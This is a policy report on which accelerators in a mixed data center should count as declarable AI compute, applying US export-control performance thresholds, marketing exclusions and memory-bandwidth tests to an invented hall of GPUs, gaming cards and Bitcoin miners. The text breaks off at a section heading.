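# Which chips in a mixed data center should count as declarable AI compute

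## What is an AI compute declaration, and what is in a mixed computing hall?

An AI compute declaration is a list of computing equipment that a company or state gives to an authority, which may check it. "Compute" means the hardware used to train and run AI models. Most of it consists of accelerators, which are processors that carry out many arithmetic operations in parallel, such as Nvidia's and AMD's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). If a chip meets the definition in the law or agreement, it is declarable and its owner must list it.

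That definition is harder to draft because AI chips can do other work and share a building with other machines. An operator may run a training cluster, a physics simulation and rows of cryptocurrency miners under one roof (a mixed fleet), and could switch some of those machines to different work overnight. Drafters can choose among four properties to sort them: a chip's rated performance, its links to other chips, the size of its cluster, and its use.

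Declaring equipment is an old first step in arms control. Parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 supplied inventories of their capital ships with their tonnage. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) cite this precedent in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit. Under their draft, each state would register the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the AI chips in its larger clusters, along with the links between them, and update the register at least every 90 days. Chips are harder to classify than battleships, and Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips.

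### What an inspector does with the list

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) sets out an inspection procedure for chips that US companies sell abroad. The operator first submits an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks and the logs that show the chips' arrival. Inspectors then count the chips on site and read the serial numbers on a random sample. If an operator has shipped out 5 percent of the chips on its list, an inspector who looks for 60 chips chosen at random from that list has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95).

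But the inspector draws that sample from the list. Avellar and Grunewald point out that inspectors can confirm the right chips are present only if they have a record of which chips should be there. A chip outside the definition never gets a record, so it won't appear in a sample of any size.

Other records are a poor substitute for a declaration. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers export controls, holds license applications and export filings, but these cover past shipments, not what is in a hall today. BIS does require inventory logs and half-yearly reports from one class of buyer, data centers it has approved as "validated end users".

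A list can also be false even when it matches what inspectors see on the floor. In 2026 US prosecutors indicted three men with ties to the server maker Super Micro, alleging a conspiracy to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme used dummy servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for equipment that had already left, and one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. The two researchers therefore want inspectors to test that the machines work and check the stickers for tampering.

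An organization might declare which large clusters it owns and what it runs on them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, treats these as separate declarations. A declaration of use is more sensitive because it covers model weights and training code, which are an AI company's most valuable secrets. A verifier has to establish that either kind of declaration is correct and complete.

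A list of data centers would be easier to compile than a list of chips, but it would cover a lot of computing that isn't AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that more than 80 percent of data-center electricity went to work other than AI. A list of every medium-sized data center would also include classified government networks, which states would be reluctant to open to foreigners.

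### Training, inference and the hardware behind them

Training is computation that sets or changes a model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Inference is computation that runs the trained model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's replies. Both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and accelerators do thousands of the individual multiplications at once.

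A chip's speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. A 64-bit number carries about 16 significant decimal digits, a 32-bit number about 7 and a 16-bit number about 3, while an 8-bit integer can take only 256 values. Rounding errors can build up in a physics simulation because each step builds on the last, but neural networks tolerate much less precise numbers. In a white paper on its MI300 chips, AMD describes reduced precision as common in machine learning and associates 32 and 64 bits with classic scientific computing.

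The table below gives peak speeds for two chips that recur throughout this report. Nvidia's H100 is a standard chip for AI. AMD's MI300A combines a GPU and 24 ordinary processor cores in one package, and AMD announced it as a part for supercomputers.

| Number format | Nvidia H100 (trillion operations per second) | AMD MI300A (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 34 | 61.3 |
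| 32-bit | 67 | 122.6 |
| 16-bit | 989 | 980.6 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 1,960 |

The supercomputer chip is almost twice as fast as the H100 at 64 bits, but the two are within one percent of each other at 16 bits, a common format for AI work.

These figures exclude the effect of sparsity, which vendors often include in their rated speeds. Sparsity is a technique in which the chip skips multiplications by zero, and it doubles the rated speed when half of a model's weights are zeros in a suitable pattern. NVIDIA's product page gives the H100 a speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits with sparsity, whereas Scher and colleagues use 989 for the same chip in their draft. AMD lists speeds both with and without sparsity for the MI300A. A rule with a speed threshold has to state which figure it uses, or an operator and an inspector could disagree about whether the same chip exceeds it.

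Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read from and write to its own memory, often matters more for inference than arithmetic speed. A model with 70 billion weights at 8 bits each fills 70 of the H100's 80 gigabytes, and the chip has to read essentially all of those weights to generate one token (a word or a piece of a word). The H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second, enough for about 48 passes through the weights, so a single user gets at most about 48 tokens per second however fast the arithmetic is. The MI300A reads 5.3 terabytes per second, which allows about 76. Operators can use much of the idle arithmetic capacity by answering many users in each pass.

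Interconnect means the links that carry data between chips, within a server or rack and across a data center. H100s in one server can exchange data at 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink, Nvidia's own link, compared with 128 over PCIe, the standard connection for cards in a computer. Training a large model depends heavily on these links because each chip works out part of the change to the weights, and the chips must pool their results before the next step can start. A cluster is a set of accelerators linked so that they can work on one job.

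### Why one hall holds several kinds of work

Simulation, graphics and AI all rely on large amounts of parallel arithmetic, so a chip that is good at one is often usable for the others. NVIDIA markets the H100 for training, inference, scientific computing and data analytics. It also advertises a feature that splits one H100 into up to seven separate partitions, so that a manager can match resources to the jobs waiting. A hall full of such chips has no fixed "AI section". The operator can train a model one month and serve it the next without rewiring anything.

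Computing halls are also mixed for financial reasons. An accelerator earns nothing while it sits idle, and groups of machines that do different work can share a power connection, a cooling plant and night staff. Older cards stay on because they still earn enough to cover the cost of their electricity.

The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in Lugano is an example of a mixed facility. Its Alps system combines Nvidia and AMD accelerators, including MI300As. The Swiss weather service runs forecasts on it, and Swiss universities used it to train the language model Apertus. Other companies combine AI computing with cryptocurrency mining. Core Scientific, a US company known for mining Bitcoin, began refitting part of its capacity for the AI cloud company CoreWeave in 2024 and continued mining with the rest.

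Scher and colleagues' draft commits states to try to avoid housing AI chips alongside unrelated computer hardware. They compare this to the START I treaty of 1991, which kept intercontinental missiles away from space-launch sites. Separation would make inspections faster, but it would not settle how to treat a chip that alternates between physics and language models, since the chip can do both in any building.

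### The example hall

The comparisons in the following sections use one invented hall, whose operator runs six groups of machines.

| Group | Equipment | Number | Present work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nvidia H100 | 1,024 | Training a model, on a fast network |
| B | Nvidia H100 | 512 | Serving a trained model to users |
| C | AMD MI300A | 256 | Physics simulation |
| D | Nvidia L40S | 256 | Rendering graphics |
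| E | Nvidia RTX 3090 | 1,000 | Mining cryptocurrency |
| F | Bitcoin mining machine | 1,000 | Mining Bitcoin |

Groups A to E hold 3,048 accelerators, half of them H100s. Groups A and B contain identical chips and differ only in their work and their network. The L40S in group D is a data-center card that Nvidia sells for both graphics and AI. The RTX 3090 in group E is a gaming card from 2020, which miners bought in large numbers because it can run almost any parallel program, including a small AI model. The machines in group F contain chips that can compute only the hash used in Bitcoin mining, so they cannot do the matrix multiplication that a neural network needs. Group F is included to test definitions based on electricity use or raw operation counts. The next section calculates each accelerator's total processing performance, a score used in US export controls.

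### Three purposes for a declaration

Which of these groups belong on the list depends on what the list is for, and proposals differ on that.

An agreement may cap the total computation in a training run, which many researchers treat as a rough proxy for how dangerous the resulting model could be. That total is speed multiplied by time, so an inspector can use a list of chips to estimate how soon a hall could break the cap. Scher and colleagues, for example, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. At peak 16-bit speed, group A performs about 1.01 × 10^18 operations per second and would reach that limit in 11.4 days. Adding group B's chips would cut the time to 7.6 days, and adding group C's as well would cut it to 6.5. Real runs achieve only part of peak speed, and these figures assume that the three groups can work together, which depends on the links between them. Even so, a declaration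 that left out B and C because neither is training at the moment would understate the hall's potential training speed by more than two fifths.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to spread training over many data centers with little loss of efficiency. On that assumption, verification has to cover small data centers as well as large ones.

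If the aim is instead to limit how widely an operator runs a model, or to stop it from running one that has failed a safety test, group B is the obvious group to declare. Group A is close behind, because its H100s could start serving users the day training ends. Less powerful hardware is harder to classify. Scher and Thiergart note that a personal laptop can already run small models that are well behind the frontier. If small models became dangerous, an agreement on deployment might have to cover machines that no one would think of as AI infrastructure, and the gaming cards in group E would come into question long before laptops did.

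A declaration can also track the whole stock of chips, whatever their current use. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect most existing chips to enter a control regime through declarations when states join it, leaving intelligence work to find the rest. They report that the research group Epoch AI, working from public sources and concentrating on large sites, had matched only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to particular facilities, though it could trace 15.7 million to an owner. A declaration for this purpose covers chips in crates and, under the draft of Scher and colleagues, broken chips until inspectors have certified their destruction.

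### Over-counting and under-counting

A definition can fail by over-counting (listing chips that do not matter to the agreement's purpose) or under-counting (leaving out chips that do).

Suppose a rule for the example hall covers "chips now training a model". It would list 1,024 chips, all in group A. For a cap on training, that list is too short, because group B has 512 identical chips that could also be used for training. For a limit on deployment, the list is wrong because on the day of the inspection it includes 1,024 chips that serve no users and omits the 512 that do. A rule that covers every accelerator would list 3,048 chips. If the gaming cards turn out to add nothing to large training runs, an inspector would waste time on a third of that list.

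An over-count is easier to notice than an under-count. An operator who has to list a thousand useless cards will complain, and the authority can amend the rule. But no one complains about or inspects chips that the definition omits, so an under-count can last for years.

Researchers disagree about whether to risk monitoring too many chips or too few. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that wide monitoring can intrude on private owners of consumer hardware and on military data centers, but they expect the danger from AI to outweigh those concerns in most cases. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to operations with thousands of high-end chips and see some merit in this because it restrains government overreach. They admit, however, that a frontier model may not need large-scale deployment to be dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer GPUs out of their analysis and defer the question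 of whether such cards could be used to break an agreement. That question applies to the 1,000 cards in group E.

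## How do US export controls measure a chip's performance?

The Bureau of Industry and Security has defined AI chips since October 2022, when it first restricted their sale to China. Its definition is entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, the US list of goods that may need an export license. The entry's two measures of a chip are its arithmetic speed and that speed per unit of silicon area. The entry also has a clause about marketing, which matters for the gaming cards in group E.

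The wording below comes from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a correction that reprints the whole entry. The latest large change was BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026), a rule aimed mainly at Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. According to a law firm's summary, Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule removed two license exceptions. Another, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), lists changes to the license requirements and to chip factories' duties but none to the performance thresholds, so the 2025 thresholds still appear to hold.

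### Total processing performance

The score is called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

A multiply-accumulate is the calculation A × B + C. Most AI work consists of multiplying tables of numbers, which takes a long series of these calculations. MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulates, in trillions, that the chip can do per second at its theoretical peak. Chip makers count the multiplication and the addition as two operations, so the formula has a 2 in it.

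Datasheet speeds usually include the factor of 2 in the TPP formula. Nvidia lists the H100 at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which is 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, so the chip's TPP at 16 bits is 989 × 16 = 15,824. Doubling the datasheet figure again would give twice the correct TPP.

Multiplying a chip's operations per second by the bit length puts different number formats on one scale. A chip can often process twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit numbers in the same time, because each is half the size, so its operations per second double although the hardware is the same. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800.

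An operation's bit length is the length of the longest input to the multiplication. AI chips often multiply 8-bit numbers and add the results to a 32-bit running total, so that the total doesn't overflow. The running total isn't an input to the multiplication, so the bit length is 8. If the running total counted, the H100's score at 8 bits would be four times as high.

The next table applies the formula to the H100 and the MI300A in each of the four formats.

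| Number format | H100 TPP | MI300A TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 2,176 | 3,923 |
| 32-bit | 2,144 | 3,923 |
| 16-bit | 15,824 | 15,690 |
| 8-bit | 15,832 | 15,680 |

The scores at 8 and 16 bits are almost identical, by design. The scores at 32 and 64 bits are much lower because both chips have special circuits for multiplying matrices of short numbers, which help little with longer ones. BIS uses each chip's highest score in any format. Without that rule, a seller could rate both chips at 64 bits, a natural format for physics research, and each would fall below the main threshold of 4,800.

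Strictly, then, the H100's score is 15,832, the figure in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The calculations below use the more common 15,824. The difference comes from rounding on Nvidia's datasheet, and no threshold lies near either figure.

### Which peak speed counts

BIS uses a chip's maximum theoretical speed, which it assumes to be "the highest value the manufacturer claims" in its literature. If the manufacturer also advertises a speed with sparsity, only the speed without it (the "dense" speed) counts. Including sparsity would double the H100's TPP to 31,664.

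A chip's theoretical peak is easy to calculate from its design. The L40S in group D has 568 tensor cores, which are Nvidia's units for multiplying tables of numbers. Each core does 256 multiply-accumulates on 8-bit numbers per clock cycle, and the chip runs at up to 2.52 billion cycles per second, for a total of about 366 trillion multiply-accumulates per second. Datasheets list this as 733 trillion operations, since each multiply-accumulate is two operations. Multiplying by 8 bits gives a TPP of 5,864. Nvidia's headline figure is 1,466 trillion operations per second, which includes sparsity.

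Chips run real jobs more slowly than their theoretical performance figure suggests, but an inspector can find that figure with only the model name and a datasheet. She doesn't have to test the operator's machines or argue about whether the operator slowed them down for the test.

When a chip has several processing units, BIS adds up their scores. The MI300A's 24 CPU cores would therefore add a small amount to its GPU's score. The table leaves this out because the GPU's 15,690 is already more than three times the threshold.

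### Performance density

A rule with only a TPP threshold would be easy to get around. If a designer split an H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,956, below the 4,800 threshold, and a buyer could order four times as many.

BIS therefore uses a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. A die is a single piece of silicon, and a package may hold several. The H100's main die measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is 15,824 / 814, or about 19.4. If the chip were split into quarters, each would have the same density and the rule would still cover them. Splitting it into ten would avoid the rule, since each piece would have a TPP of about 1,582 and BIS lists nothing below 1,600, but a buyer would have to link ten times as many chips to do the same work.

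The applicable area includes every logic die made with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the surface of the silicon. Chip makers use them in nearly all processes of 16 nanometres or finer. Memory doesn't count, and neither do logic dies from older processes with flat transistors. If they did, a designer could lower a chip's performance density by adding cheap, old silicon to the package.

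The die area of some products is hard to determine. AMD's MI300A has 13 dies, four of which mainly carry data between the others. All 13 are logic dies made with non-planar processes, so calculating the area means finding the size of each. An inspector can skip this for the MI300A because its TPP is above 4,800, and chips above that level are listed at any density.

### The thresholds

Paragraph 3A090.a covers a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, or with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more. Paragraph 3A090.b covers a band below that. It takes in chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and also chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. The two paragraphs fit together like this:

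| TPP | Density below 1.6 | Density 1.6 to under 3.2 | Density 3.2 to under 5.92 | Density 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | .a | .a | .a | .a |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | Not listed | .b | .b | .a |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | Not listed | Not listed | .b | .a |
| Under 1,600 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

In practice, almost no chips fall in the "not listed" cell in the second row. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 needs more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon to bring its density below 1.6, and current lithography machines can print only about 858 square millimetres in one exposure. A designer would have to spread the chip over at least two large dies to stay out of paragraph .b.

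BIS's first version of 3A090 also tested the speed of the links between chips. In October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced that version with the simpler paragraphs .a and .b.

The entry applies regardless of what a maker calls its product. A note to it lists GPUs, TPUs, neural processors, reprogrammable chips and application-specific chips, among others. The same calculations apply to Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs.

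Paragraph .c covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips use, if it delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its package. The H100 and the MI300A both contain such memory, but BIS excludes memory that shares a package with a processor if the package's main function is processing. A declaration that copied the whole entry would therefore count an H100 once, and would list memory separately only if the operator held memory stacks that were not installed in chips.

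Newer chips are far above these thresholds. National Law Review estimates a TPP of 36,000 for Nvidia's B200, which is 7.5 times the main threshold. In a January rule, BIS (2026) moved some license applications for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, the chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the applicant must meet other conditions. AMD's MI325X, which National Law Review puts at a TPP of 20,919, only just qualifies. Every chip in the example hall is within both of these higher limits, so they would not distinguish between the hall's chips.

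### Chips "not designed or marketed" for data centers

The gaming cards in group E pass the performance test. An RTX 3090 does about 285 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity, which gives a TPP of 2,280. Its die is about 628 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 3.6. Its TPP and performance density put it in paragraph .b.

Note 2 to the entry then excludes the RTX 3090. The note removes a chip from paragraphs .a and .b if the chip is not "designed or marketed" for use in data centers and its TPP is below 4,800. Nvidia built the RTX 3090 for gamers and sold it to them, and its TPP is 2,280. The operator of the example hall has put a thousand of these cards in a data center, but the exclusion depends on the product, not its location, so moving a card does not change whether it falls within the definition.

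Nvidia has used the same chip design, GA102, in both markets, for the RTX 3090 and for the A40, a data-center card with a TPP of about 2,400. The A40 stays in paragraph .b. If the operator replaced the thousand gaming cards with a thousand A40s, all the new cards would be declarable, though the hall's computing power would barely change. The manufacturer therefore has some control over what the definition covers.

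A chip that scores 4,800 or more is on the list however it is marketed. The L40S and the RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, both use Nvidia's AD102 chip design and run at up to 2.52 billion cycles per second. Nvidia enables 568 tensor cores on the L40S and 512 on the RTX 4090, so the L40S scores 5,864 and the RTX 4090 scores 5,285. The L40S has twice as much memory (48 gigabytes) and relies on a server's fans to cool it, while the RTX 4090 has its own fans. Paragraph .a covers both cards, even though Nvidia sells the RTX 4090 for desktop computers.

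The difference in marketing still affects whether an exporter can ship without applying for a license. For a gaming card at or above 4,800, an exporter may be able to do so under one of two license exceptions, Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA). An exporter of the L40S can't use either. Data-center chips in paragraph .b are also eligible for both.

Someone who borrows the US rule for a declaration has to decide whether to copy its exceptions along with its definition. The definition alone would put an RTX 4090 on the list, but the exceptions would remove it, although the card has about nine tenths of the L40S's score. The exceptions exist to ease trade in consumer goods, which is not a reason to leave a chip out of an inventory, so the definition alone seems the better model.

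### The verdict for the example hall

Here are the results for all six groups. The last column multiplies each chip's TPP by the number of chips.

| Group | Chip | TPP per chip | Density | Listed? | Group TPP (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,024 H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | Yes, .a | 16.2 |
| B | 512 H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | Yes, .a | 8.1 |
| C | 256 MI300A | 15,690 | Not needed | Yes, .a | 4.0 |
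| D | 256 L40S | 5,864 | 9.6 | Yes, .a | 1.5 |
| E | 1,000 RTX 3090 | 2,280 | 3.6 | No, marketing clause | 2.3 |
| F | 1,000 Bitcoin machines | None | None | No | None |

The operator would declare 2,048 chips with an aggregate TPP of about 29.8 million, the equivalent of 1,885 H100s. The definition leaves out the 1,000 gaming cards, which make up a third of the hall's accelerators but only 7 percent of its total TPP, equivalent on paper to about 144 H100s. In the November 2026 rule, BIS sums TPP in the same way to set a limit of 12,000,000 on the computing that a data center may provide to certain foreign customers without a license requirement. Group A alone exceeds that limit.

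Groups A and B receive the same verdict because TPP does not depend on what a chip is doing or which network it is on. The same is true of group C, so an outsider who knew only the scores could not tell that its chips ran the simulations.

Group E's exclusion is less secure than it appears in the table, because it depends on which paragraphs a drafter copies. If the drafter copies only paragraph .a, the RTX 3090's performance figures are enough to exclude it, and the marketing clause isn't needed. If the drafter copies both paragraphs but omits the marketing clause, all thousand cards are included.

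The Bitcoin machines in group F are excluded because their MacTOPS is zero. Bitcoin's hash function uses only additions, bit shifts and logical operations on 32-bit numbers. The type of chip doesn't exempt them, since the note to the entry names application-specific chips. A definition based on raw operations would give a very different result. A machine that computes 100 trillion hashes per second, at a few thousand simple operations per hash, does several hundred times as many operations per second as an H100 does at 16 bits.

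### Servers that contain listed chips

Operators seldom buy accelerators as bare chips. Nvidia sells H100s on boards and in servers that hold eight of them, so an export rule limited to bare chips would miss nearly all of the trade. Paragraph .a of a companion entry, 4A090, therefore covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain chips at or above the 3A090.a limits, as Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) explains.

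Many servers already fall under another entry on the control list. A server with strong encryption, for example, may fall under 5A002, which covers information security equipment. The original rule covered these servers with a general phrase about any other listed item that met the performance parameters. In 2023 BIS replaced that phrase with paragraphs ending in ".z" in nine entries, so that exporters can find the right one by name. A 5A002 server that contains H100s becomes a 5A002.z item. In June 2026 BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that its guidance on Chinese-headquartered buyers applies to 3A090.a chips and to the 4A090.a and .z items that contain them.

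The test still applies to each chip separately. Eight RTX 3090s in one server have a combined TPP of 18,240, more than an H100's. But each card is outside 3A090, and a further note to the entry extends that exclusion to the 4A090 and .z classifications, so the server is not listed either.

A declaration therefore has to state its unit of counting. Group A's 1,024 H100s fill 128 eight-chip servers. An operator could truthfully report either number, and an inspector who read "128" as a count of chips would underestimate the group by a factor of eight. A register that lists the number and model of chips in each server would avoid this problem.

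### Chips without a public datasheet

All of these calculations start from a manufacturer's published speeds. But some companies publish little about the chips they design for their own use, and a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs may not know how fast the finished product will be.

When a factory or packaging company wants to export a logic chip made with an advanced process, BIS requires it to presume that the chip belongs in 3A090.a and is for data centers. Under the 2025 text, the exporter can overcome this presumption with a datasheet or other statement of the chip's TPP and density from a designer that BIS has approved or treats as authorized. It can also show that the transistor count in the finished package is within the 30 billion limit, as long as the factory itself or an approved packaging company vouches for the count. For packages without high-bandwidth memory,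 the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029.

The November 2026 rule narrowed these options. According to Morrison Foerster, the remaining routes for a designer without approved or authorized status now depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is based. Holland & Knight adds that designers headquartered outside a set of allied countries and Taiwan can no longer count as authorized, and names Israel as a notable case.

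A transistor count would divide the example hall the same way TPP does. The H100 has about 80 billion transistors, the L40S 76 billion and the MI300A 146 billion, while the RTX 3090 has 28 billion. But the count is a cruder measure, because some large server processors with no special circuits for AI also have more than 30 billion transistors. A declaration based on the count alone would include these machines, which contribute little to training or running models.

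The factory can estimate the transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, but BIS warns that this may give a figure well above the true one. This method could put the RTX 3090's chip over 30 billion. For borderline cases, the factory can estimate the count by running standard design software on the chip's layout file. An inspector in a data center would not normally have that file and would have to get it from the designer or the factory.

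## What does a performance threshold miss, and what does it wrongly catch?

If the operator of the example hall replaced the 512 H100s in group B, which serve a trained model to users, with 512 Nvidia H20s, it would declare 1,536 chips under the US definition instead of 2,048. The declared TPP would fall from about 29.8 million to 21.7 million. Yet at moderate load, users could get answers slightly faster than before.

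A score based on arithmetic alone can under-count AI compute, as with the H20, which Nvidia designed for Chinese customers after BIS tightened its thresholds in October 2023. It can also over-count, because some ordinary server processors now do enough arithmetic to exceed the lower US thresholds.

### A chip designed to stay under the threshold

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank that opposed sales of the H20 to China, lists the chip's speed as 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 296 trillion at 8 bits. Multiplying either speed by its bit length gives a TPP of 2,368, about 1 percent below the 2,400 at which the lower US band begins. The H20 would still fall in that band if its performance density were 3.2 or more, but it uses the same die as the H100, so its density is only about 2.9.

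Nvidia reached these numbers by disabling parts of a faster chip. According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the disabled parts in the H20 and several other models for China were computing cores or links between chips. Disabling cores lowers both TPP and density, because density is TPP divided by the whole area of the die, including the disabled circuits.

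Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed but not its memory, which holds 96 gigabytes and reads 4 terabytes per second, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, cite an estimate that the H20 is six times less powerful than the H200, a version of the H100 with faster memory. That is about right for arithmetic, where the H200 is 6.7 times as fast, but the H200 has only 1.2 times the memory bandwidth.

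By April 2025 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered H20s worth about $16 billion, which IFP estimated at 1.3 million chips. The H20 was outside entry 3A090, so BIS could not use the chip's score to block the sale. IFP argued that BIS could instead use a rule against supplying chips for a "supercomputer" in China. BIS's definition includes any system that can do 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet. About 2,700 H20s reach that speed, so the buyers would have had to divide their order among almost 500 separate clusters to stay within the law.

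That month the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China, citing the risk that the chip would be used in supercomputers. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or combination of the two. The government had stopped using TPP to describe the chips it was worried about. In July 2025 it said it would grant the licenses. Chinese authorities called on companies to boycott the H20 in favor of domestic chips, according to *NVIDIA całkowicie traci chiński rynek akceleratorów AI*, an article on the Polish trade site PurePC.

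### Why memory limits the speed of text generation

Because a chip has to read all of a model's weights for each token, its memory bandwidth limits how fast it can answer a single user. In the earlier example of 70 billion weights at 8 bits each, the H100 takes about 21 milliseconds to read the weights. The arithmetic takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 140 billion operations, which the chip can do in 0.07 milliseconds. With a single user, the arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99 percent of the time. A chip with faster arithmetic and the same memory would not produce that user's text any sooner.

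When an operator answers a batch of users in each pass, arithmetic time grows with the batch but the time spent reading weights does not. The two times are equal at about 295 users on the H100 and about 37 on the H20. The H20 is faster for batches of up to about 44 users and slower beyond that. At 128 users it would need about 61 milliseconds per pass, while the H100 would still need 21.

Each user's conversation also takes up memory. In a model such as Meta's Llama 3 70B, 1,000 tokens of conversation occupy about a third of a gigabyte. Once the weights are loaded, the H100 has room for about 30 such conversations and the H20 for almost 80. A single H100 would therefore run out of memory before its faster arithmetic gave it any advantage. Operators often spread a model over several chips, which leaves more room for conversations and allows larger batches. *LIMINAL* (2025), which models text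 generation on different chip designs, likewise increases the batch from 1 to 64 users but stops early if the memory is full.

IFP, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the H20 is about 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference. The H20 has 1.19 times the H100's memory bandwidth, so the claim is plausible for small batches, but it would not hold for very large ones. Real chips also run slower than their bandwidth would allow. *RPU* (2026), a proposal for a processor built to generate text, notes that existing systems struggle to use their full memory bandwidth when batches are small.

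The table compares TPP with memory bandwidth for six chips. The last column shows the maximum number of tokens per second for one user, calculated by dividing the bandwidth by the size of a 20-gigabyte model, which fits on all six chips.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | In US entry 3A090? | Tokens per second, one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Yes, .a | 240 |
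| Nvidia H100 | 15,824 | 3,350 | Yes, .a | 168 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | No | 200 |
| Nvidia L40S | 5,864 | 864 | Yes, .a | 43 |
| Nvidia RTX 3090 | 2,280 | 936 | No | 47 |
| Intel Xeon Platinum 8592+ | 3,041 | 358 | Yes, .b | 18 |

The H20 is almost five times as fast as the L40S on this measure, but only the L40S is in the US entry. The score is better at ranking chips for training, because training uses large batches and keeps the arithmetic circuits busy.

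A chip designed to meet the US limits can outperform a restricted one. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) searched for compliant designs, and the best were 27 percent faster than a restricted chip at generating text. They were only 4 percent faster at processing the user's prompt, which depends more on arithmetic because the chip can handle all of the prompt's tokens together. These designs were modelled, not built. Ning and Wentzlaff also found that chips with the same theoretical speed vary widely in how fast they run real work. Adding limits on a chip's architecture to the speed test made the spread up to 42.4 times narrower.

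### The memory test of January 2026

The H20 notice went to one company, but in January 2026 BIS put a numerical limit on memory bandwidth into a published rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule, described earlier, allows case-by-case review of sales to China for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM is the ordinary type of computer memory, and high-bandwidth memory is made of stacked DRAM. BIS gives the H200 as an example of a chip that qualifies.

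This test only decides how officials review an application for a chip already in entry 3A090. To make the H20 declarable, a drafter would instead need a rule that lists any chip with either a high TPP or a high memory bandwidth. BIS's bandwidth figure of 6,500 gigabytes per second would be too high, because the H20 has only 4,000. A threshold of 3,000 would add the H20 without changing the example hall's declaration, because the hall's only chips above it, the H100s and MI300As, are already declarable. A threshold of 900 would also make the thousand gaming cards in group E declarable.

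IFP suggested two ways to change the US definition. BIS could list every data-center chip that shares a package with a type of high-bandwidth memory it already controls, or it could add a memory bandwidth threshold to the existing ones for TPP and density. IFP considers the packaging rule simpler because BIS could reuse existing definitions, but it thinks the bandwidth threshold would be easier to update.

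A bandwidth threshold needs to specify which memory connections count, because a processor may have memory in its own package, memory elsewhere on the circuit board and access to other chips' memory over a network. BIS counts the bandwidth to all DRAM, wherever it is, unless that bandwidth is already counted in the chip's "interconnect bandwidth". An exporter therefore cannot leave a connection out of both totals.

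Some chips instead get their bandwidth from SRAM, fast memory built into the processor itself. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a chip from the company Groq that reads about 80 terabytes per second from a few hundred megabytes of SRAM. Cerebras's wafer-sized processor uses SRAM in the same way. BIS's memory test leaves SRAM out, so it would miss the Groq chip, which has 24 times the H100's bandwidth. A TPP threshold would still catch it, because Groq's first chip does about 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 6,000.

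### Many chips just below the line

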